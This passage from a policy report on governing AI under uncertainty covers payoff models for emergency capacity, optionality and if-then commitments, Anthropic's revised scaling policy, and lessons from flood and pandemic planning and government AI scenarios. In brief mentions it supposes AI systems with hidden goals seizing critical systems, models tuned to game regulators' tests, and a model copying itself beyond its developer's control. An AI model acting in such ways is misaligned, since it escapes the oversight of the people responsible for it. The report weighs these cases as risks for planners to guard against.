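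If adoption is irreversible, a full trial could leave the country stuck with the damage. With the same payoffs and a 30% chance of harm, waiting until the second period is worth 0.9 points and adopting everywhere at once is worth 1.9. Adopting in 60% of the economy first is worth about 2.8, so Gans finds a case for starting, but cautiously.

He places work by the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles closer to the lab-learning side. They study "beta testing", which can reveal harms without adoption, and compare its value to developers with its value to society under different kinds of regulation. If testing can find the harm, a government can delay release and still learn, though the three economists don't directly ask how fast adoption should be.

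Which model fits depends on the harm. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in the company's own checks, and its faults appeared in real hospitals. Keeping such tools out of every hospital would therefore also keep their faults hidden. A better way to wait is to run a trial in a few hospitals that can switch the tool off. Specialists can test in a laboratory whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen, and releasing the model to find out would be reckless.

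Neither kind of learning reveals much about AI research inside the companies, so a government still needs early access to their data.

### Adding an emergency capacity

Preparing for an emergency can change which programme is better in the earlier payoff example. Suppose the government adds a trained response team, secure facilities and agreed procedures to the diffusion push. This emergency capacity lowers the payoff by 5 points in either future and adds 50 in a takeoff if warning comes in time.

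| Programme | Payoff in a takeoff | Payoff in slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion push alone | 0 | 80 |
| Push with emergency capacity, warning in time | 45 | 75 |
| Push with emergency capacity, warning too late | −5 | 75 |

If warning is certain, the capacity is worth having when 50*p* is greater than 5, so the chance of a takeoff, *p*, must be above 0.1. The prepared push also beats the mixed programme's scores of 40 and 60 in the two futures. A government that would have settled for a compromise can therefore do better by backing adoption and having the capacity as insurance.

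Warning is rarely certain. If it comes in time with probability *q*, the capacity pays when

*p* × *q* > 0.1.

The chance that warning comes in time, *q*, must be at least 33% at *p* = 0.3 and at least 71% at *p* = 0.14. False alarms raise the required *q*. If there were a 10% chance of setting off the emergency response by mistake in slow diffusion, and doing so lost 20 points, the required *q* at *p* = 0.3 would rise from 33% to 43%.

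Better monitoring can be worth more than the cost of the capacity. At *p* = 0.3, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 6 points. A ministry that spends its whole budget on a response team, and nothing on monitoring to tell when to use it, has probably allocated the money badly.

If warning is certain, minimax regret favours the prepared push, whose largest regret is 15, over the mixed programme, whose largest regret is 20. But if officials list "takeoff with late warning" as a separate future, the prepared push has a regret of 65 there, and minimax regret favours the mixed programme again. Someone who distrusts all estimates of *q* therefore has a reason to start some takeoff preparations now.

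### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to buy options like this on a very large scale. In *Radical Optionality*, they advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the staff, information and legal authority to regulate well later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier AI company Anthropic, promoted the idea in *Import AI 456* (2026) as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

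Winter and Bullock start from the premise that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, though nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They think AI's military uses mean it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the capacity for oversight takes years to build. Much of their case depends on this last premise, because a government that could hire a testing team in a month could wait.

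Their proposals include:

- Frontier developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence. Auditors would later check both the policies and whether companies follow them.
- The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law.
- Governments would test models themselves, pay specialists more and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency.
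- Regulators would define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changes.
- The US government would write voluntary security standards to protect models from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

The budget is the "radical" part. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, even if there is a 95% chance the money is wasted. They say the burden on companies and the effect on innovation would be "negligible".

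The claim holds up best for reporting requirements. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Companies asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, but none that would have had to report objected to the basic idea. The estimate covers only sending the reports. A company that already runs the tests has little more to do, but one that must design new tests for the regulator may need many more staff.

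Winter and Bullock concede that audits burden companies more than reports do, that reporting rules could become onerous, and that overly broad protection for whistleblowers could help employees leave with trade secrets. They reply that good design can prevent most of these problems, but this is in tension with their own argument that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. One of their examples is a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

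A less visible drawback of flexible definitions is that a small firm exempt today can't be sure it will be exempt next year. California's 2024 safety bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. A regulator could have changed the threshold quickly in response, but doing so could have ended some small firms' exemptions.

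A regulatory power held in reserve can discourage investment before anyone uses it, because firms respond to rules they expect. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That figure doesn't apply directly to reporting rules, since paying for injuries is a much heavier burden than filing reports.

The argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker than the rest. However high the stakes, officials have to estimate how much a programme would change. In the payoff example, the emergency capacity adds at most 50 points if a takeoff happens. At *p* = 0.1, its expected benefit is therefore at most 5 points, and a government that gave up more than that for it would lose on average. Money may not be the main limit either, since AI companies can far outbid governments for the same specialists.

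So "negligible" fairly describes modest reporting duties and the government's own hiring and testing. It is doubtful for audits and open-ended authority. It would be wrong for powers to halt development, and Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers.

Winter and Bullock leave out emergency powers because governments could abuse them. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But officials might need those powers in a real emergency, to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model. Without them, a well-informed government might see a takeoff coming and still have to wait for a new law. By Winter and Bullock's count, the US Congress passed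 only 27 laws in 2023. Legislators could grant a narrow power in advance, with an expiry date and prompt court review, which would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

People who can't agree on a forecast may still agree on what to do if something specific happens. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes pledges of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or even further development. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction until the company can reliably stop customers from getting that help. Someone who thinks no such model will appear soon can support the rule because they expect it to burden developers very little.

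Winter and Bullock suggest that regulations could include conditional rules of this kind. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for government planning, including AI systems handling software projects that last several weeks and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example of an agreed signal that an intelligence explosion has begun.

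| What happens | Who can measure it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction | The developer or outside testers | The developer under a pledge, a regulator under a law | Stronger safeguards, or delay until they are ready |
| AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own | Independent evaluators with long enough tasks | Government planners | They revise plans that assume powerful AI is far off |
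| AI does half of AI research | Mainly the AI companies | Government planners, if they can see the data | They revise the same plans and treat a takeoff as possibly under way |

The last trigger shows how hard triggers are to word. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the working hours, half of the tasks or half of the code. If AI wrote most of the code while people chose every experiment, a company could truthfully report being either above or below the threshold.

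Sarma and colleagues ask for concrete triggers but warn against tying them to fixed, automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to organise regular assessment.

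However, a review with no consequences is easy to ignore. A government could have the trigger start a temporary measure, such as a 60-day delay before release and immediate access for government testers. A named minister would then have to extend or end the measure by a set date. Officials would still choose the final response, but doing nothing would no longer be the easiest choice.

Existing frameworks mostly lack even a trigger for updating them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that none specified what information should lead to an update. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before adding a system to its list of high-risk uses. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily see this as a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate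 everything. That is a good reason not to fix the response in advance, but a weaker reason not to specify when someone must decide.

### Late warnings and closing windows

A warning can fail because AI improves suddenly between two tests. Kolt and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems when earlier models had solved 2%. OpenAI had access to most of those problems, which makes the jump harder to interpret and such a score harder to rely on as a trigger.

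Steady improvement can be just as easy to miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. Winter and Bullock compare this with forecasts of solar power. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

Better evidence may also arrive too late to be useful. Lockdowns and border closures work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and achieve much less once the disease has spread. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention in AI could weaken over time in the same way. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning still applies, but here doing nothing is the irreversible choice.

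Some opportunities will disappear even if someone is watching for a trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence. While neither knows who will develop it first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has developed it, that country has little reason to sign. AI researchers will also lose most of their influence once AI can do their work, because that influence comes from companies competing to hire them.

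International rules can last a long time too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules written that soon could therefore last for decades despite being based on very little knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions include temporary norms and if-then clauses, such as limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun.

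They want governments to do only some things early. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, paying more people to search for drugs by hand brings limited benefits. But negotiating new institutions and treaties can take years, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. The same is true of recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing. A warning six months ahead is "in time" if the government already has a team, but not if it needs three years to build one, so *q* depends partly on how much the government has already done.

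The capacity also has to survive until someone needs it. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect, because officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. If *r* is the chance that a capacity still exists when warning comes, the condition in the payoff example becomes *p* × *q* × *r* > 0.1. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.6, the capacity is worth buying if it is sure to last (0.18), but not if there is an even chance that the next government scraps it (0.09). Creating the capacity by law rather than executive order makes it harder to scrap, but harder to update.

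### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company that makes an if-then promise can usually rewrite it. Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

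One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company, like any one-sided slowdown, might only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Changing a promise openly is also more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it later.

Anthropic's new policy no longer requires it to stop when its rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The condition for stopping has also become harder for outsiders to check, because knowing whether Anthropic has a significant lead means comparing its unreleased models with those of its competitors. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and it would lose money by pausing.

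A government whose emergency plan relied on the original pledge would have lost that part of the plan without having any say. A legal requirement on every frontier developer would remove much of the competitive reason for backing out, at least among companies in the same country. Short of that, a government could require companies to give notice before weakening a safety commitment, and begin a review when it receives one.

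## Methods and lessons from flood and pandemic planning

Water managers have long faced a similar problem. A flood barrier or reservoir takes years to build and can last for generations, and nobody knows how high the sea will rise or how much rain will fall in that time. They have developed methods for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast, and some of these plans are now old enough to judge. Before COVID-19, British pandemic planners instead prepared mainly for one disease.

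### Testing a plan against many futures

Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method that works the other way round. In *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. They go through five steps:

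1. Officials, experts and the people affected list their goals, the policies they could choose and the things they are unsure about. They don't have to agree on any probabilities.
2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Each run is one possible future.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
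4. Officials compare what each policy would gain and give up.
5. They revise the policies to deal with the weaknesses and run the new versions through the model, until they settle on one.

Suppose analysts test the diffusion push from the earlier payoff example in 500 simulated futures, and it fails in 100 of them. A search program might find that 80 of those failures are among the 95 futures in which AI does most AI research and officials get less than a year's warning. These two conditions cover 80% of the failures, and the push fails in 84% of the futures that meet both. Adding more conditions might improve one of these figures but would make the description harder for officials to use. Ministers could discuss these two specific conditions instead of the chance of a takeoff in general.

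RDM makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary because it identifies the important ones by finding where the plan fails, rather than relying on officials to imagine them. Some arbitrariness remains, since analysts still choose the model and how widely to vary each assumption.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, used the method to re-examine its 2005 long-term plan. The plan would have met rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND began testing the plan in 200 futures up to 2030, which differed in climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out the plan. The model added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages. The agency used a satisficing standard, counting the plan as failing if the total was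 at least 20% above its original best estimate.

The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. A combination of three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs: rainfall dropping by 10% or more, the share of rain reaching underground stores dropping by 3% or more, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well.

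RAND then tried a version in which the agency took the same early actions but compared projected supply and demand every five years and adjusted its plan if the gap passed a set limit. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose to combine these reviews with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25.

Most of the improvement came from the promise to check and adjust. In the model, the agency acts whenever the gap gets too large, but a real agency might put off an expensive decision. The number of failures depends on the range of climates the analysts tested, so it isn't a forecast. The cost comparison was also rough because RAND, lacking better data, ranked the alternatives by how hard they would be to carry out.

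RAND also applied the method to a US law that guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew the law and wanted to know if renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would cover. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, and concluded that the law would burden taxpayers. In RAND's runs, the law saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

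Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played an important part in the debate, though RAND is judging its own work. The disagreement is still instructive for AI policy because it shows how a single assumption about what the government would do after a disaster led two respected agencies to the wrong answer for most plausible futures.

### The Thames plan

An adaptive plan also needs an order for its measures. *Adaptive pathways* are sequences of measures with points at which planners can switch from one to another. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed them into a full method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. A planner commits to some short-term actions and sets up a framework for choosing later ones. They tried the method on water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta.

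Each measure has a *tipping point*, the condition at which it no longer does its job. For example, a wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by another 40 centimetres. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the 40 centimetres. They also need to know the *lead time*, which is how long the replacement takes to plan and build. Work has to start when

(tipping point − present level) ÷ yearly rise = lead time.

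If the replacement takes 20 years and the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the sea is 20 centimetres below the tipping point. If the sea rises half as fast, planners can wait until it is 10 centimetres below. The trigger for starting work therefore has to come well before the tipping point, by a margin that depends on the rate of change.

London has relied on this approach since 2012, when the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners. The estuary's defences protect about 1.4 million people. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the sea there could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher of the official climate scenarios. The planners chose not to build for that much sea-level rise immediately.

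The best-known part of the system is the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river that closes against dangerous tides. It may become unworkable before the sea is high enough to flow over it. Brand and Haigh, who helped develop a tool for projecting its closures, put the limit at an average of 50 a year because engineers need time between closures for maintenance. The Environment Agency explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that higher walls upstream would let it allow higher tides up the river and close the gates less often. Raising the walls would therefore delay the Barrier's tipping point.

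The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) puts the tipping point downstream of the Barrier at a water level of 5.24 metres above the British reference height at Southend-on-Sea, for a tide with a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. Once the level of that rare tide passes 5.24 metres, the downstream defences need to be 0.3 or 0.6 metres higher, depending on the place.

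| Measure | Why it is needed or stops being enough | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain defences and reserve land for later ones | Tides rise and defences deteriorate | Until 2035 |
| Stop closing the Barrier for smaller river floods | Rising tides use up the closures it can manage | By 2035 |
| Raise defences upstream | Existing walls force the Barrier to close for more tides | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | The rare tide at Southend passes 5.24 metres | Depends on the water level |
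| Upgrade or replace the Barrier | The earlier measures can no longer keep the risk low enough | Decide by 2040, finish by 2070 |

The dates for the Barrier and river floods come from the Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, and the first phase of the plan comes from its *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*. The seven options for the last row include improving the present Barrier and building a new one, possibly with locks so that ships can pass when the gates are shut.

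The Agency tracks ten indicators, such as sea level, river flows and the number of people living on the floodplain. In *Aims and objectives*, it commits to reviewing the indicators every five years and updating the plan at least every ten. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise was accelerating and that defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. In the 2023 update, the Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the decision about the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It kept all the options for the Barrier open.

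The 2023 version is still the current plan. The Agency published a summary of the 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, according to its page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*.

The reviews have already changed the plan's deadlines, which is good evidence that planners can follow through on a promise to revise an adaptive plan. It is too early to know whether the Agency will build everything on time. Insurance Business' *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* reports that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. A decision in 2040 would leave 30 years before the 2070 deadline, with no time for a planning dispute or a late decision. Closures of the existing barrier are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, according to the same article, which cites the Financial Times.

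The Agency expects the Barrier to keep protecting London until 2070, according to the BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*. If closures reach their limit by 2035, protecting London until 2070 will depend heavily on the upstream walls and on using the Barrier less for river floods. Adaptive planning reduces the need to predict the sea level in 2100, but planners still have to predict how long construction will take and how well interim measures will work.

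### Preparing for influenza

Almost all of the British government's years of pandemic planning before COVID-19 focused on influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as COVID-19 arrived.

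The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and that trying would waste resources. Officials therefore planned to treat the sick and cope with large numbers of deaths, and paid much less attention to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or the effects of closing schools and businesses. In its 2017 National Risk Register, the government listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, but expected an outbreak to cause up to about 100 deaths. Officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, in 2016, but did not then build a system for tracing contacts on a national scale.

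Several of the influenza preparations were still useful:

- A standing group of disease modellers, set up to advise on influenza, began working on COVID-19.
- Officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.
- Researchers had approved studies waiting for a pandemic, so they could start collecting data from patients quickly.
- Hospitals used the stockpile of masks, gloves and aprons, although it held at most about two weeks' supply of most items and no gowns.

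The antiviral drugs and advance contracts for influenza vaccine were useless against a coronavirus. The assumption that officials couldn't stop the spread did more damage, because it had discouraged them from preparing the measures that some Asian countries used to contain the virus early.

People and procedures mostly carried over to a different virus, but products made for a specific one did not. Similarly, a government team that knows how to test models and brief ministers could help with an AI threat nobody had predicted, while a filter built to block one kind of request might not. But even general-purpose equipment can run short if officials plan for too little of it, as they did with masks.

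Besides the focus on influenza, the Inquiry blamed overstretched public services, poor public health and officials' failure to act on lessons from exercises. Preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union had also taken staff away from pandemic work. A broader strategy alone wouldn't have fixed these problems. Even so, the Inquiry recommended replacing single "reasonable worst-case" scenarios with a wider range, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and bringing in outsiders to challenge official thinking.

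Britain did face an influenza pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than planners had feared. Dame Deirdre Hine's official review counted 457 deaths in the UK. Patients used only a small part of the large antiviral stockpile. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in January 2014 that the government had spent £424 million on one of the drugs, Tamiflu, and had written off £74 million of that because the health service kept poor records of how it stored the drug.

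An unused stockpile can still have been a sensible hedge, because the government bought it before knowing how severe the next pandemic would be. The weak evidence that the drug worked was a bigger problem. A 2014 review by Tom Jefferson and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers later linked drugs of this type to fewer deaths among patients already in hospital. Much of the trial data was unpublished when the government bought the drug, and officials could have insisted on seeing it first.

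The government's 2009 vaccine contract with Baxter had a break clause, so the government could end it when it needed fewer doses. The contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause, and the government had to negotiate its way out. A government reserving computing power or specialist staff for an AI emergency might reasonably pay extra for a break clause, particularly if it thinks the emergency is unlikely.

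### Models built for AI

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) is one of the very few studies to apply RDM to AI. It tested 81 combinations of policies to encourage or discourage automation in thousands of simulated futures. It distinguished *horizontal* automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from *vertical* automation, in which machines get better at tasks that are already automated. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how much tasks depended on one another.

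Sytsma measured growth in income and inequality, each policy's regret and how often it reached a given goal. All the best combinations strongly encouraged vertical automation, whichever goal he used. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it was to automate new tasks and how quickly automation would spread on its own. A finance ministry could monitor both factors and adjust its incentives if they changed, much as the California water agency did with its three climate conditions.

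But these policies are robust only for income and inequality. The results don't cover accidents, cyber attacks or the loss of control over an AI system, and a policy that did well on growth might make any of these more likely. Sytsma's model is therefore more useful for planning for the economic effects of slow diffusion than for choosing between speeding up diffusion and preparing for takeoff.

Running a model many times is also not enough to make an analysis robust. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* uses repeated simulations from 2025 to 2045 to compare a world that adopts autonomous AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. On average, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year and is nearly four times larger by 2045. A steady gap of that size would make the economy only about twice as large after 20 years, so a few simulations with extremely fast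 growth are probably raising the average. The simulations with agents also assume that developers have solved the safety problems. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how much money is at stake, but a government deciding whether to limit agents needs to know what happens if it is false.

### What makes AI harder

The people arguing over California's water disagreed about future rainfall, but they could use a single model of how rain, groundwater and imports become supply. In AI policy, people disagree about the model itself. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) offers a partial answer in *exploratory modelling*, where researchers assume that there are many plausible models and study how the conclusions change from one to another. On this view, a simulation can be useful without predicting anything, for example by showing which assumptions a plan relies on.

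In AI policy, analysts could start with the condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for self-sustaining progress, *s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1. They could test each policy with sums from well below 1 to well above it, under both slow and fast adoption. If a policy did well whether the sum was above or below 1, a government wouldn't have to decide who was right about the feedback loop. Modelling how that loop would affect jobs, attacks or the behaviour of governments would be much harder, because there is little data on how very capable AI would affect any of them.

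Running more simulations can't reveal something that every model leaves out. British officials could have simulated a thousand influenza pandemics of different severity and still assumed in each that nobody could stop the spread. The group choosing the models for AI should therefore include people who disagree about the basic mechanism, such as a researcher who expects a takeoff and a specialist in how hospitals adopt technology. One shared model would be cheaper, but its mistakes would affect every ministry that used it.

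The speed of AI progress is probably a more serious obstacle. The California agency reviews its water plan every five years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every five months, it would double 12 times between reviews, and AI systems would be handling tasks about 4,000 times as long. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long, but it suggests that reviews of frontier AI should be months apart.

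Officials can hold reviews more often, but they can't speed up hiring or lawmaking as much. In 2023, the Environment Agency brought its upstream deadline forward by 15 years and still had 27 years to do the work. A government that learned a takeoff would come two years sooner than expected might have no time left. Kolt and colleagues want policymakers to have the resources to act early and then scale up, which would help because expanding a small testing team is faster than creating one.

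If AI diffuses slowly, speed is much less of a problem. Changes in employment and hospital use appear over years, and government statisticians already measure many of them, so officials could review labour and health policy much as they review flood defences. A sensible government might check frontier AI frequently and review its effects on the economy less often.

AI companies and rival governments also react to plans, unlike the sea. A company might tune its model to pass a regulator's test. RDM can account for some of these reactions by treating them as another uncertain input, as RAND did with Congress. If the reactions depend on the policy chosen, analysts need a separate range of reactions for each policy.

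In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests reducing the uncertainty by asking the companies in advance. He thinks AI developers have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and too little into coordinating a response if prevention fails. For example, a company might know what it would do if a model copied itself outside the company's control, but not what cloud providers or regulators would do.

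He proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans that list what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents. Companies with better plans might get easier access to public contracts. Companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

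The registry uses RDM's idea of testing plans against many futures but doesn't need an agreed simulation. It would also give officials early notice if two companies were relying on the same cloud provider to shut something down. But Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers, because ambiguity gives them more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A company could also file an impressive plan for an unlikely scenario and a weak one for the scenario that would hurt its business. Without the financial penalty, companies might file little more than statements of good intent.

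Finally, thresholds are much harder to measure for AI than for floods. The Environment Agency can measure the water level with a gauge at Southend. Even in flood planning, a single year's count can mislead. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, which equals its yearly limit, but that limit is an average over many years, and the Barrier has closed only a little over 220 times since 1982. AI capability tests are noisier than such counts, and people also disagree about what the tests measure. IFP, a US think tank, wants governments to prepare measures for slowing AI progress if companies automate AI research and serious risks result, but someone would have to decide when both conditions had been met.

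A threshold set too low causes false alarms, and people stop taking it seriously, while one set too high lets harm build up before anyone acts. Uncertainty about a threshold can also reduce cooperation. Mengesha points to experiments in which players could avoid a shared disaster only by contributing enough money between them. When players didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Companies that disagree about when AI becomes dangerous may have the same trouble agreeing on when to slow down.

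Officials can still use part of the Thames method without a gauge or a simulation. For each measure, they can write down what would make it stop working, what they would notice first and how long a replacement would take. Suppose a government relies on AI companies to share their test results voluntarily. The arrangement stops working when an important developer withdraws, and a law requiring the results might take two years to pass. If officials start drafting the law only when the developer withdraws, they will go without that developer's results for those two years. They would do better to draft it now, as the Thames planners are reserving land before they know which defences they will build on it.

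## Scenario exercises and the scoring of policies

A government without a simulation it trusts can still describe a few possible futures and ask how its policies would do in each. The British government, OECD researchers and International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff have built scenarios for this purpose. A European think tank has gone further and scored more than forty policies against five futures.

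### Five British futures

The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but are hard to predict: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the Office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible futures.

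Many of the 32 futures made little sense, so the Office compared the outcomes in pairs and removed every future that contained an implausible pair. This is quicker than judging each future whole, because each pair appears in eight futures. If experts decide that a pair can't occur together, they can discard all eight at once. But one bad judgement can also remove a quarter of the futures. Thirteen survived, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

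For the June 2026 edition, the Office kept the method but rewrote the contents. It now treats job losses separately from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. This brings the number of uncertainties to six, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

| Future | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Firms give AI little autonomy, growth barely rises and few kinds of job disappear |
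| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, AI is cheap and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still oversee most work, the economy booms and many new jobs appear |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Firms remove people from most tasks, many office workers lose their jobs and most profits go abroad |
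| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Science advances by decades in a few years, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2, on a scale where 5 is safest. Even if a minister knew that progress would slow down, she couldn't tell from that whether to expect a wave of cyber attacks. Nor would knowing that AI would match most office workers tell her how many of them would need income support.

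The five futures leave two gaps. Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026, so none describes a complete stall. The Office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it acknowledges that adoption of very capable AI could stay low if access is limited or if laws and habits discourage its use. A department that tests its plans only against these five could easily miss a future in which AI companies make rapid progress while hospitals and offices barely change.

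The Office left out any action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. Take-Off is therefore closer to a description of what might happen if the government did nothing than to a forecast.

### Whether scenarios need odds

The Office declines to say how likely each future is, arguing that more data and calculated probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, which makes it hard to assign separate chances that add up to 100%.

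These are good reasons not to publish precise figures, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off. Without guidance, officials may treat the five futures as equally likely. The experts chose them for variety, so officials can't infer how likely a slowdown is from the fact that progress slows in two of the five.

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* gives steady progress a 50% chance over 36 months and accelerating progress 45%, and its *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives a plateau the remaining 5%. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%. The two groups defined fast progress differently, so some of the gap may come from wording. Publishing the numbers lets a minister see that the two groups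 differ and ask why.

Scenarios can also go out of date before anyone uses them. The Office wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025, and had to rewrite the whole set a year later. CFG, the think tank that later scored the policies, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in July 2025. In its plateau scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and models still make basic reasoning mistakes. METR's measurements in early 2026 fit that scenario poorly, so a planner who still expected a plateau would need a new explanation for it.

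The OECD's scenarios fill one of the gaps in the British set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the same four. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was when the paper was written. The working paper doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

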